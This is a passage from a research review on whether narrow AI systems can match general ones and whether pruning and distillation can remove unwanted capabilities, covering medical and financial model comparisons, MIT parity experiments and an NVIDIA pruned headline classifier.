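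The evidence on finished products conflicts. The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which general models such as Claude and Gemini did better than dedicated medical tools. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In that study, 149 practising US doctors compared unlabelled pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Doctors had originally typed the questions into OpenEvidence. The main measure was wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored plus 25 per cent, Claude and Gemini about minus 2, and GPT-5.5 minus 21.

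OpenEvidence supplied the main set of questions and sent out the surveys, and about half of the doctors had OpenEvidence accounts. Its lead was smaller among doctors without accounts, and its accuracy score fell to plus 14 on questions from an outside benchmark. It still led in both cases, so its advantage is probably real but smaller than the main figure.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer result from 150 simulated consultations in Polish. The clinical system Doctorina scored highest for diagnosis, followed by the general model Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5 was slightly ahead on choosing tests and treatment.

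These products provide little evidence about whether a narrow model can be good at medicine, because developers can build a clinical product by adding chosen sources, instructions and a way of presenting answers to a general model. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customisation, and say that general models may be able to serve the same purpose.

### Nearly every specialist starts as a generalist

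The medical models in these studies drew heavily on the general models they were built from. Google's Med-PaLM, an early medical model, began as a general model with 540 billion weights. The success of these models shows that developers can add medical skill to a general model, but not that medical training alone would have been enough.

BioMedLM comes closer to testing that. Its developers trained the 2.7-billion-weight model from scratch on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and reported a score of about 57 per cent on MedMCQA. The much newer models in Medmarks averaged 66 per cent. BioMedLM's score is respectable for such a small model, and *Survey of Specialized Large Language Model* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites it as proof that careful design can beat size. But biomedical papers also contain plenty of ordinary English, statistics and argument, so training on PubMed is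 less narrow than it sounds. The survey's broader claim, that specialised models now consistently beat general ones, doesn't fit the results from Medmarks or MEDSYN.

In finance, Bloomberg presented BloombergGPT in March 2023, a model with 50 billion weights that it had trained from scratch. Yang and colleagues credit it with record results in judging sentiment and recognising the names of companies and people. Only about half of its training text was financial, and the rest was general. GPT-4, a general model released the same month, soon beat it on several financial tests.

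Later financial models have mostly followed the medical pattern of tuning a general model. *FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on financial problems that take several calculation steps. The best of the five finance-specific models got 53 per cent of final answers right. Qwen2.5 7B, a general model of about the same size, got 65 per cent, and most of the frontier models got more than 80 per cent.

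None of this isolates breadth as the cause. Newer general models also have more training data and better reasoning training, which may fully explain their lead in medicine. A fair test would be to train two models of the same size from scratch with the same amount of computing, one on broad text and the other on medicine plus the minimum of ordinary language. None of the comparisons above does this at the scale of a useful medical assistant, although small experiments at MIT suggest one reason why broad training can speed up the learning of a narrow skill.

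### Strong systems trained on one kind of data

Narrow training has worked very well outside language. AlphaFold 2 learned from protein sequences and measured protein structures, without any biology texts, and in 2020 it finished far ahead of its rivals in CASP, a blind contest in predicting protein shapes.

Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast learned from 39 years of records of the global atmosphere. It takes the weather now and six hours ago, predicts the weather six hours ahead, and repeats the step to reach ten days. Remi Lam and colleagues reported in 2023 that the model, with only 37 million weights, beat the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

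AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, went further and used no human examples. Given only the rules, it learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. For each position its network gives a probability $p_a$ to every legal move $a$ and predicts the result of the game as a number $v$. Training mainly reduces

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where $z$ is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and $\pi_a$ is how strongly a search through possible continuations favoured move $a$. The first term improves the network's judgement of positions, and the second teaches it to prefer the moves that the search preferred. Every game produces new training data with a certain score attached.

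These tasks have features that most medical work lacks. The input has a fixed form, such as a board or a grid of temperatures, and contains nearly everything the system needs. Success is easy to measure, so the system can learn from vast numbers of scored examples. Neither the input nor the output involves open-ended language. The finished system can also be narrow because people had already used a lot of general knowledge to work out the problem and design the system. For example, biologists knew that related protein sequences give evidence about a protein's shape, and the weather records come partly from physical models of the atmosphere.

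Such systems are also bounded in a way that fine-tuned chatbots are not. AlphaZero's Go network takes in a Go position and outputs moves and a predicted result. No prompt can make it write malicious software, because it can't read prompts or write programs. Someone with the weights would have to replace its input and output, then teach it language and programming almost from scratch. A narrow system can still be dangerous within its own field, which is why some developers filter the training data of protein models.

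Some medical tasks are easier to confine than others. A system that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease has a fixed type of input, a short list of outputs and specialists' grades to learn from. Google's 2016 system started from a network trained on everyday photographs, but it output only a grade. Writing a discharge note is much harder to confine, and doctors may disagree about what belongs in it. Developers still start with a general model for that task, and if they want to limit it, they have to find a way to remove capabilities from it.

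## The MIT experiments on learning and isolating narrow skills

A developer could avoid removing capabilities by training a model only on narrow data. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied a case where this fails, and then what happens when a developer cuts a narrow network out of a broad one instead. All three worked at MIT, and Tegmark also co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others. Their clearest results come from toy networks, whose behavior is easier to explain, but it is harder to know how much of it applies to a chatbot.

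### Learning a skill through its parts

The parity of a row of bits is 1 if the row contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The parity of a long row can be computed from the parities of shorter ones. One way to find the parity of 16 bits is to split them into four groups of four, find the parity of each group, and take the parity of the four answers.

| | Bits | Number of ones | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
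| Group A | 0111 | 3 | 1 |
| Group B | 0110 | 2 | 0 |
| Group C | 1000 | 1 | 1 |
| Group D | 1110 | 3 | 1 |
| All 16 bits, counted directly | 0111 0110 1000 1110 | 9 | 1 |
| The four group parities | 1011 | 3 | 1 |

In the MIT task, each input has 64 data bits and four control bits. Each control bit is paired with a fixed set of four data bits, which the network has to discover. When only one control bit is on, the right answer is the parity of its four data bits. When all four are on, the right answer is the parity of all 16. The other 48 data bits are noise. Michaud and colleagues call this task compositional multitask sparse parity.

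The MIT team trained 40 small networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, on an equal mix of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Of these, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, typically in under 200 million. When the team trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, none learned it within two billion examples. The networks that failed had usually seen more examples of the combined task than those that succeeded, because it made up only a fifth of the mix.

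Parity is hard to learn directly because a network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still guesses right only half the time. The missing bit flips the answer whenever it changes. Training works by small changes that reduce the error, and almost no small change does so until the network uses nearly all the right bits. There are about 4.9 × 10^14 ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Training doesn't try these sets one by one, but the numbers give a sense of how much easier the simple tasks are. Once a network can compute the four simple parities, the combined task is only the parity of those four values.

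Michaud and colleagues suggest that the networks compute the simple parities in their first hidden layer (a layer of neurons between input and output) and combine them in the second. Networks with a single hidden layer did learn the combined task less reliably (in 19 of 40 runs) and much more slowly. Widening that layer to match the deeper networks' total size did not help (16 of 40). But as the team points out, even networks without a second hidden layer did better with the simple examples than without them, so broad training must also help in some other way.

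### How often breadth is necessary

Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is fairly contrived and that it's unclear whether real tasks show similarly strong effects. In many fields, narrow data is enough. They give the example of self-driving cars, which don't need to train on a broad body of text. AlphaZero and GraphCast are other examples.

Even on parity tasks, simple skills don't always come first. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, propose that the time a network takes to learn a skill $q$ is roughly

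$$T_q \propto \frac{\kappa_q}{p_q}$$

where $p_q$ is the share of training examples that require the skill and $\kappa_q$ is how hard it is to learn given the skills the network already has. In the MIT task, leaving out the simple parities makes $\kappa$ enormous for the combined one. Minniti and colleagues tested a milder case, in which each harder task builds on a simpler one but a network can also learn it directly. When the harder tasks came up 1.1 times as often as the simpler ones, the networks learned the simpler ones first. When they came up five times as often, the networks learned most of the harder tasks first, apparently by a direct shortcut. So whether a skill needs its parts depends on how hard the direct route is and on what the training data contains.

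There is some evidence from language models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) hypothesises that models learn component tasks no later than the composite tasks that depend on them. That order would fit the MIT result but wouldn't prove that the components are necessary, since they may just be easier. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) comes closer to testing whether they are necessary. Models first practised two component skills, recalling memorised facts and using information in the prompt. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on problems that need both skills then nearly doubled their scores. Models that had practised only one of the skills generalised little after the same reinforcement learning. Models that had instead practised the combined problems barely improved, even though they started reinforcement learning from a similar score.

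I think the lesson for narrow AI is weaker than "broad data is necessary".

The four simple parities are parts of the combined task, not general knowledge, and a developer who knew the parts could supply them and leave out everything else. But nobody has such a list for summarising discharge notes, and a broad body of text is a convenient way to include parts that nobody thought of. The combined task's dependence on its parts also limits what a developer can remove later, because a network that computes the 16-bit parity from the short ones has to keep the circuits for the short ones.

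### Why deleting neurons is a blunt tool

Neural networks usually have distributed representations, in which a skill or concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping a skill in one place. This makes narrowing a general model harder than it would be if each skill had its own neurons, because a developer could then simply delete the neurons for everything else.

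Another possible reason is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons. A feature here is any property of the input that the network tracks, such as whether a text is in French. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features. It can give them the directions

$$(1,\ 0),\quad (-0.5,\ 0.87),\quad (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

which are 120 degrees apart. If the features rarely occur together, later layers can still tell which one is present. But a developer who wants to remove only the second feature can't do it by deleting a neuron. Without the first neuron, the first feature disappears and the other two remain distinguishable. Without the second neuron, the first feature survives and the other two become identical. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found arrangements like this in small networks in 2022.

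To see how much this matters for pruning, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks. Each family had three simple parities of three bits and one combined parity of nine bits, and the families had no data bits in common. The team then tried to keep one combined task and remove the other. For each neuron $g$, they calculated

$$s_g = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x;\theta),y) - L(f(x;\theta_g^*),y)\right]\right|$$

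Here $L$ is the network's error on an example of the wanted task, $\theta$ is the original weights, and $\theta_g^*$ is the same weights with neuron $g$ deleted. The score is the average change in error that the deletion causes. The team deleted the neurons with the lowest scores first, then retrained the network for 1,000 steps. That is too few steps to learn a combined task from scratch, so any skill that came back must have partly survived the deletions.

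Plain pruning often failed to separate the two skills. When the team deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping the wanted task recoverable, they could often recover some of the unwanted one too. Some neurons had high scores for tasks in both families. The outcome varied a lot with the random starting weights, and in some networks the same procedure did remove the unwanted skill robustly. A developer using this method would therefore have to test each model.

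### A penalty that clears out unused neurons

The team got better results by training the network further on the wanted task before pruning, with a penalty called the group lasso. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x;\theta),y)\right] + \lambda \sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

where each group $g$ contains all the weights into and out of one neuron, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root gives the overall size of a neuron's weights. Four neurons of size 1 cost 4, while a single neuron of size 2 costs only 2, although the sum of the squared weights is the same. The penalty therefore favours using a few neurons heavily over using many lightly. It also pulls just as hard on a small neuron as on a large one, so a neuron that doesn't help with the wanted task shrinks all the way to zero.

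After 10,000 steps of this training, the team could delete more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. This result bears on the strongest of the three claims a developer might make, that nobody can easily make the system do the task. But the recovery attempts were short, and the network was tiny. Someone with enough examples could presumably teach it the missing parities again.

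In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) applied a similar penalty from the start of training. They trained small networks on five arithmetic tasks at once while penalising the size of every individual weight. When they kept only the weights most important for one task, the network still did that task well but did the others worse. The separation was uneven. On a measure of how far each weight served a single task, the deepest of three blocks of weights reached a median of 0.88 under a fairly strong penalty, against 0.28 with none, while the block nearest the input stayed largely shared between tasks. Shi and colleagues tested the reduced networks without retraining them, so it remains unclear how quickly retraining would restore the other tasks.

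### Even digits and Python code

Michaud and colleagues then compared ways of making a small specialist network on more natural tasks. They began with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a general network with two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons that classified the digits with 98.7 per cent accuracy. The specialist had to recognise only even digits, with at least 97 per cent accuracy. The team tried training small networks from scratch, distilling the general network into small ones, and pruning the general network in two ways, with and without the group lasso.

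Both kinds of pruning needed fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch for a network of a given size. They could also produce smaller networks. The other methods couldn't consistently reach 97 per cent with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. But the group lasso was very sensitive to its settings, and it often worked best to prune quickly, let performance collapse and then repair it.

For language models, the narrow task was predicting the next token in Python files. The team pruned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, and retrained what remained on Python. They compared it with new models either trained from scratch or distilled from the larger Llama 3.1 8B. For a given model size and amount of training data, pruning again clearly outperformed both. The group lasso made the model easier to prune but slightly worse at Python, and pruning and retraining without it seemed more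 efficient overall.

This is useful advice for someone who already has a general model, but it is weaker evidence on whether narrow training can match broad training, because the pruned model started from Llama's trained weights, while the models it was compared with started from random weights. The team also did not tune the training settings for each model size, and describes the finding as tentative.

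### Random pruning and "Python neurons"

The most surprising result was that targeted pruning of Llama lost its early advantage over random pruning, the team's control, during retraining. In one comparison, the team removed half of each model's neurons and a fifth of the dimensions of its residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the targeted model matched the original's error of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model had an error of 1.301.

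Deleting neurons at random did not do the lasting damage to Python prediction that would be expected if Llama had one set of "Python neurons" and a separate set for everything else. This suggests that the ability to predict Python is spread widely across the model, or that the remaining neurons can easily compensate for the missing ones. *DRPruning* (2024) also found that different pruning decisions led to similar prediction error, and attributed this to interchangeable parameters.

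Another explanation is that the scores were inaccurate. Deleting each part of a language model in turn to measure the effect would take too long, so Michaud and colleagues estimated it from the gradient, the rate at which the error changes as a weight changes. They multiplied each weight in a part by its gradient, added up the results and ignored the sign of the total.

When they checked these estimates against real deletions, the correlation (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream, so the half of the "targeted" method that chose dimensions was itself close to random. *PALS* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It used gradient-based scores to decide how much to prune from each layer, and the results were worse than with random choices.

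Targeting may matter more when retraining is short. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama models and retrained them on at most a few million tokens. Using school maths problems to choose what to delete preserved maths ability better than using general text, although general instructions were the best retraining data. The unit of pruning matters too. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) reports that deleting half the experts from a mixture-of-experts model left its coding score intact but badly damaged general chat. For an ordinary model like Llama 3.2 1B, the MIT result at least means that good Python performance after pruning is not evidence that the developer found and kept the Python parts.

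### Smaller, but perhaps not narrower

Michaud and colleagues admit that these experiments have a large gap because they never tested the digit and Python models outside their narrow tasks. The experiments therefore don't show whether the pruned digit network could still recognise a 7, or how much the pruned Llama still knew about history. They show that pruning can shrink a model while keeping one skill, but not that the other skills were gone or would be hard to restore.

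Some loss seems very likely, since the heaviest pruning removed 95 per cent of Llama's neurons. But if Python skill can recover from random deletions, retraining the model on other skills might restore them too. The team checked this only in the toy networks.

Lower scores on other subjects would not have settled the question either, because a pruned model could fail a history exam by giving incoherent replies, even if it retained the knowledge. Salim and colleagues found that pruning damages a model's ability to follow instructions long before it destroys most of its knowledge. Removing 30 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B cut its score on an instruction-following test from 0.74 to 0.41. They think much of the apparent loss of maths skill came from incoherent replies.

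### Many circuits or one algorithm

The paper ends with an open question about what makes a general model general. The model may have learned many separate circuits, each a set of connected parts that performs a particular computation. A developer should then, in principle, be able to transfer the relevant circuits to a small model and get a strong specialist. If generality comes instead from a single shared algorithm, a narrow system as strong as a general one may be much harder to build.

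The best recent evidence for separate circuits comes from another MIT group's paper, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). The group studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they found the 0.1 per cent of neurons that most influenced the answer. Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of these neurons on average, against 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Disrupting one task's neurons cut accuracy by 25.9 per cent on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5 per cent on tasks in other domains.

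These domains are broad, however. Formal reasoning includes maths, logic and code, and Han and colleagues found that maths and code tasks use many of the same neurons. A developer might therefore find it easier to separate code from social reasoning than from arithmetic.

Other experiments found both specialised and shared parts. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) disabled attention heads, which move information between tokens in a language model. Disabling five of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5 7B lowered its score on school maths by about 60 points and its average on general tests by one. But disabling one "universal" head in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its maths score by 81 points, its code score by 63 and its general average by 38.

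A low test score does not necessarily show that knowledge has been removed from a model. In two smaller Llama models, disabling one head reduced scores on both MMLU and a test of hazardous knowledge to about the level of guessing, while scores on other general tests barely changed. Bair and colleagues suspect that the head handles multiple-choice knowledge questions, so the knowledge itself may have been untouched.

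How separate the circuits look also depends on the size of the parts researchers examine. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks in five models. When they treated attention heads and whole blocks of neurons as the parts, disabling a task's own circuit did little more damage to it than disabling another task's. When they used individual neurons, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 points more than disabling another task's. But typically, less than 5 per cent of the neurons important for one example were also important in at least half of the others, which would make it hard to list the neurons to keep for even a single task.

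Arithmetic is a good test of whether a model uses one algorithm across formats, since "2 + 5" and "two plus five" are the same problem. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models sums written in numerals, English words and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4 per cent with numerals, 36.4 per cent with English words and 6.8 per cent with Italian words. The circuits for numerals and English words overlapped only partly, and those for numerals and Italian words overlapped even less, so the models had no single procedure for addition. Models with more overlap between their numeral and English circuits did better on the English sums.

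Together, these experiments favour the view that models have specialised circuits that depend on shared machinery. Most of them damage a skill, though, and a developer of narrow AI needs to know whether a skill can work without the rest of the model. In a preliminary test, Bair and colleagues kept the heads specific to a task and disabled most of the others, and the model did the task badly. They did not report retraining the model afterwards, the step that made the pruned Python models work again.

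## A financial news classifier cut from a 32-billion-parameter model

The MIT team tested its pruned Llama only on Python. Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, measured both the target skill and the model's other abilities, and did so on a much larger model. The three researchers, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, wanted a cheap, fast model for sorting financial headlines. They took Qwen3-32B, an open general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and cut it to 16 per cent of its original size.

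The job is to assign each headline to one of 34 event types, such as a credit rating change, a product recall or a cyberattack, or to "other". Another NVIDIA model invented about 500,000 headlines, and Qwen3-32B supplied the right answers. The main score is macro F1. For each class $c$,

$$F1_c = \frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}$$

where $P_c$ is the share of headlines the model put in the class that belong there, and $R_c$ is the share of the class's headlines that it found. The average over all 35 classes gives rare events the same weight as common ones. Because Qwen's own answers are the answer key, Qwen scores a perfect 1. Every other model's score measures how closely it agrees with Qwen, which isn't quite the same as reading the news correctly.

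### Cutting and retraining in turns

The team pruned Qwen in two directions, removing whole layers and making the remaining ones thinner. To choose the layers, they calculated for each layer $i$

$$BI_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\cos(X_i, X_{i+1})\right]$$

where $X_i$ is the list of numbers that enters the layer for a given token and $X_{i+1}$ is the list that leaves it. A layer that barely changes the direction of these numbers scores close to zero and goes first. To choose what to trim inside the layers, the team used scores based on how active each part was. An automatic search then compared several mixes of depth and width with the same total size and kept the best. Lopsided cuts went badly. Relying mostly on removing layers cost accuracy, relying mostly on thinning them made the later training unstable, and removing many attention heads did heavy damage.

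After each cut, the team trained the smaller model on headlines, with the original Qwen as its teacher. The training used the standard distillation loss, which measures the gap between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, averaged over every token of the response. In the main version, four rounds of pruning and training shrank the model to 79, 58, 37 and finally 16 per cent of its original size, and the number of training headlines doubled each round, from 25,000 to 200,000. The final model has 5.24 billion weights and 33 layers, down from 64 layers in the original.

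Shrinking the model in more steps improved its performance on the task. A single cut to 16 per cent gave a macro F1 of 0.713, two steps gave 0.739, three gave 0.758 and four gave 0.776. The number of steps made little difference to the final MMLU score, which seemed to depend mainly on how small the model ended up.

### Labels alone or written reasoning

A student can learn from the label alone, which is only a few tokens long. It can also learn from the reasoning that Qwen writes before choosing a label, which runs to hundreds or thousands of tokens. The reasoning carries far more information per headline, but it can swamp the part that counts. If a response has 500 tokens of reasoning and a two-token label, a plain average gives the label 0.4 per cent of the loss. When the team trained this way, the student didn't reliably learn to classify. They fixed this by averaging the two parts separately:

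$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\bar{\ell}_{\text{label}} + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{\ell}_{\text{reasoning}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the label accounts for half the loss however long the reasoning is.

The team tried both kinds of training material with full distillation, which updates all the weights in the layers, and with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. The LoRA students learned from Qwen's written text but not from its probabilities for other tokens. For a model cut to half size, full distillation on labels and reasoning gave the best macro F1 and needed the fewest examples. Full distillation on labels alone gave erratic results, and more data didn't always improve them.

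### The task survived and general knowledge did not

The table shows a version of the process in which each cut is smaller than the last. It also includes an unpruned model given the same headline training and a half-size model before any retraining. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, so random guessing scores about 10 per cent.

| Model | Size (% of original) | Macro F1 | MMLU (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
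|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 100 | 1 (by definition) | 83.6 | 65.5 |
| Distilled on headlines, not pruned | 100 | 0.85 | about 82 | 57–59 |
| Pruned, not retrained | 50 | – | 40.3 | 17.2 |
| Pruned and distilled, round 1 | 73 | 0.77 | 72.0 | 49.1 |
| Round 2 | 50 | 0.77 | 51.4 | 25.0 |
| Round 3 | 31 | 0.75 | 37.3 | 13.6 |
| Round 4 | 16 | 0.77 | 25.5 | 9.2 |
| Round 5 | 5 | 0.64 | 25.0 | 5.9 |

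Training on 200,000 headlines barely narrowed the unpruned model. Its MMLU score was within two points of Qwen's published score, although its MMLU-Pro score fell by more. Nearly all the narrowing came from pruning. As the model shrank from 73 to 16 per cent of its original size, its task score hardly changed, while its MMLU score fell from 72 to roughly the level of guessing. The version with equal cuts did slightly better at 16 per cent, with a macro F1 of 0.776 and an MMLU score of 26.9.

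Ghita and colleagues point out that compression explains only about a third of the final model's distance from a perfect score. The unpruned model had lost 0.15 through training alone. Some of that loss probably arose because the students learned from answers Qwen gave after reasoning, while the test used answers it gave without reasoning.

This is a very good result for a company that wants a headline sorter. It also shows that expertise in this one task doesn't need generality, since a model with almost no measurable exam knowledge can achieve most of a general model's performance at sorting headlines into fixed classes. But the task is easy, because the prompt defines all the event types and gives an example of each, so the model needs only to understand a short sentence and match it to a list. Summarising a discharge note demands much more, and the classifier's success is little evidence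 that a model this reduced could do it.

### General knowledge came back without general data

The half-size model regained general knowledge when it was retrained only on financial headlines with Qwen's reasoning included, whether by LoRA or full distillation. This is the most awkward finding for anyone who wants a bound. Before retraining, the model scored 40.3 per cent on MMLU. When the team trained copies on the headlines' labels alone, LoRA kept the score close to that, while full distillation reduced general knowledge further as the data increased.

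Distillation after pruning restored some of the lost performance on general benchmarks. A model cut to 48 per cent of Qwen's size in one step, then distilled on 25,000 headlines with reasoning, scored 46.9 per cent on MMLU and 21.4 on MMLU-Pro, against 40.3 and 17.2 for the slightly larger model without retraining. A model cut to 50 per cent in two rounds, with distillation after each, scored 51.4 and 25.0. After the usual correction for guessing, the MMLU score was about 20 per cent without retraining and 35 for the two-round model, compared with 78 for the original Qwen. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of retraining, since the gentler pruning may have done less damage.

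Much of the general knowledge was probably still in the remaining weights, and pruning had damaged some shared mechanism needed to use it, since headlines about recalls and rating changes are unlikely to teach a model anatomy or ancient history. The reasoning consists of long passages of connected English, which would exercise that mechanism in a way that a two-token label doesn't. The LoRA result supports this explanation, because LoRA left every surviving weight unchanged and added relatively few new ones, yet with the largest datasets it restored more general knowledge than full distillation did. Ghita and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the reasoning anchors the student to the teacher's broader behaviour. Some of the gain could still be new learning, since MMLU includes subjects such as accounting and economics. A breakdown by subject would help show how much.

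Retraining doesn't always restore the abilities a model loses in pruning. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning pruned models on Wikipedia text repaired their next-token prediction quite well but was less effective at restoring their ability to answer knowledge questions.

Still, training a model on one narrow job may not keep it narrow. Suppose a bank buys the half-size classifier with a statement of what the model doesn't know, and later retrains it on fresh headlines with written reasoning to keep it up to date. The bank could unintentionally make the model more general, and the supplier's statement would no longer be true. The 16 per cent model apparently didn't become more general, since its MMLU score was still near 25 after training on 200,000 headlines with reasoning. But it is large enough to hold general knowledge, since general models of similar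 size know far more.

### Pruning towards a chosen job

The NVIDIA team kept the parts that mattered most to the model's overall functioning, then retrained it on headlines to restore its performance on the task. In *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead chose what to cut based on the job and did no retraining. In their method, Cus-Prun, they define a job by its language, domain and task, such as Korean, law and summarising.

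For each of these three, the team collects documents that have it in common and vary in everything else. The Korean set, for example, covers many domains and tasks. The method then measures how much each neuron $i$ matters to a document $c$ by removing it and recording the change in its layer's output:

$$r_i(c) = \lVert h_{\setminus i}(c) - h(c)\rVert_2$$

Neurons that score low on every document in the Korean set count as irrelevant to Korean. The method does the same for law and for summarising, and finally deletes

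$$\tilde{N}_{\text{Korean}} \cap \tilde{N}_{\text{law}} \cap \tilde{N}_{\text{summarising}}$$

where each $\tilde{N}$ is a set of irrelevant neurons. A neuron has to be irrelevant to all three before it goes.

Zhao and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B in this way for three tasks. The models kept 92 per cent of the original's performance on Korean legal summaries, 83 per cent on English medical questions and 94 per cent on judging the sentiment of Chinese shopping reviews. In a broader set of tests, they removed up to 45 per cent of the model by also cutting some whole layers. At 45 per cent, the average score on specialist tasks fell from 59.7 to 50.6. MMLU fell from 63.1 to 48.4, which left the model with about three-fifths of its original lead over random guessing.

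Zhao and colleagues present the pruned model's remaining general abilities as a strength, and for a customer who wants a smaller model they are. These abilities survive because of the deletion rule. A neuron that helps with Korean recipes stays in the Korean legal model because it is relevant to Korean. The "expert" model stays good at its chosen job but can still do many other things. At 25 per cent pruning, the school maths score fell from 58.3 to 37.0, a larger drop than in general knowledge, but nobody had aimed to remove maths ability.

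### What a score at the level of guessing shows

The 16 per cent classifier appears to be a much better candidate for a bounded model, since it does its job but fails an exam in 57 subjects. That failure is more reassuring if the knowledge is forgotten than if it is only displaced, a distinction drawn in *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (2023).

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, found a lot of displacement in lighter pruning. They set half the weights in Qwen3-8B to zero and asked it factual questions in nine languages. The share it answered correctly in its own words fell from 46.9 to 37.8 per cent. But when they gave each model ten attempts per question, the share with at least one correct answer barely changed, from 57.0 to 56.3 per cent. On questions where the original model could both produce the answer and pick it from a list, the pruned model often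 could only pick it. In those cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth out of about 152,000 tokens.

This makes a failure on MMLU stronger evidence of lost knowledge than a failure to answer an open question, because MMLU lists the right answer among its options. A model that had only demoted its knowledge in this way would usually still choose correctly. Wen and colleagues also found that smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to recognise answers. So the NVIDIA classifier has probably lost much of its knowledge, or at least lost access to it more thoroughly than these lightly pruned models did.

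But a chance-level score can also come from damage to whatever a model uses to take the test. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports that MMLU scores held up fairly well as layers were deleted, then dropped suddenly to chance, for many models when between 20 and 55 per cent of the layers were gone. The paper interprets the drop as the point where essential knowledge disappears. A sudden fall across MMLU's 57 subjects could also come from losing a part they all depend on, like the attention head that Bair and colleagues disabled in two small Llama models.

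The NVIDIA results contain signs of this problem. One model, cut to 10 per cent of the original size, scored 2.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, well below chance, so it probably failed to give usable answers to most questions. Another version of the classifier, cut to 36 per cent, fell to a macro F1 of 0.10 on its own task, though the probabilities it assigned to the 35 classes were about as good as those of neighbouring models. Apparently it could still distinguish the classes, which its answers alone would not have shown, but had trouble writing the labels in the right format. After another cut and another round of distillation, its score recovered to 0.73.

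MMLU also leaves out many abilities a buyer might worry about. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, thinned the layers of two small Llama models and found that knowledge and maths scores fell steadily while some other abilities held up. With 40 per cent of the relevant neurons removed, the smaller model's instruction-following score rose from 10.4 to 15.2 per cent, though both scores are low. The headline classifier clearly still understands a fair amount of English and can tell a lawsuit from a merger, but a multiple-choice exam can't show whether it could write a convincing scam email.

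### Nobody tried to restore what was lost

Neither study deliberately tried to restore the lost abilities. General knowledge returned at half size as a side effect of training for the task. Zhao and colleagues did no training after pruning and leave open whether their pruned models can be trained further. The obvious next experiment is a relearning test on the 5-billion-weight classifier. Until someone runs one, the classifier's chance-level MMLU score supports only a weak claim about the model as delivered.

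Research suggests that further training may not fully repair a pruned model. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examined a public Llama model that had lost half its layers and then been distilled on about 94 billion tokens. The model kept only 49 per cent of its original score on school maths and 34 per cent on a programming test. *PASER* (2025), which proposes a way to choose data for such repairs, concludes that recovery levels off when pruning has removed the structures a capability depends on, however good the data.

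That suggests heavy pruning is harder to undo than fine-tuning, since a side network a thousandth of the model's size restored most of the maths ability a fine-tuned model had lost. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the repairs to pruned models aimed to restore a general model, and someone with a bad purpose may need only one skill. The Llama study notes that the pruned model's makers reported better results after further training that included maths and code. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) also found that pruned maths and code models clearly regained accuracy when fine-tuned on those tasks.

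A company that needs only the labels can limit its classifier more simply by running the model on its own servers and returning only one of the 35 class names. This works as long as nobody else gets the weights.

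## Removing experts from DeepSeek-R1

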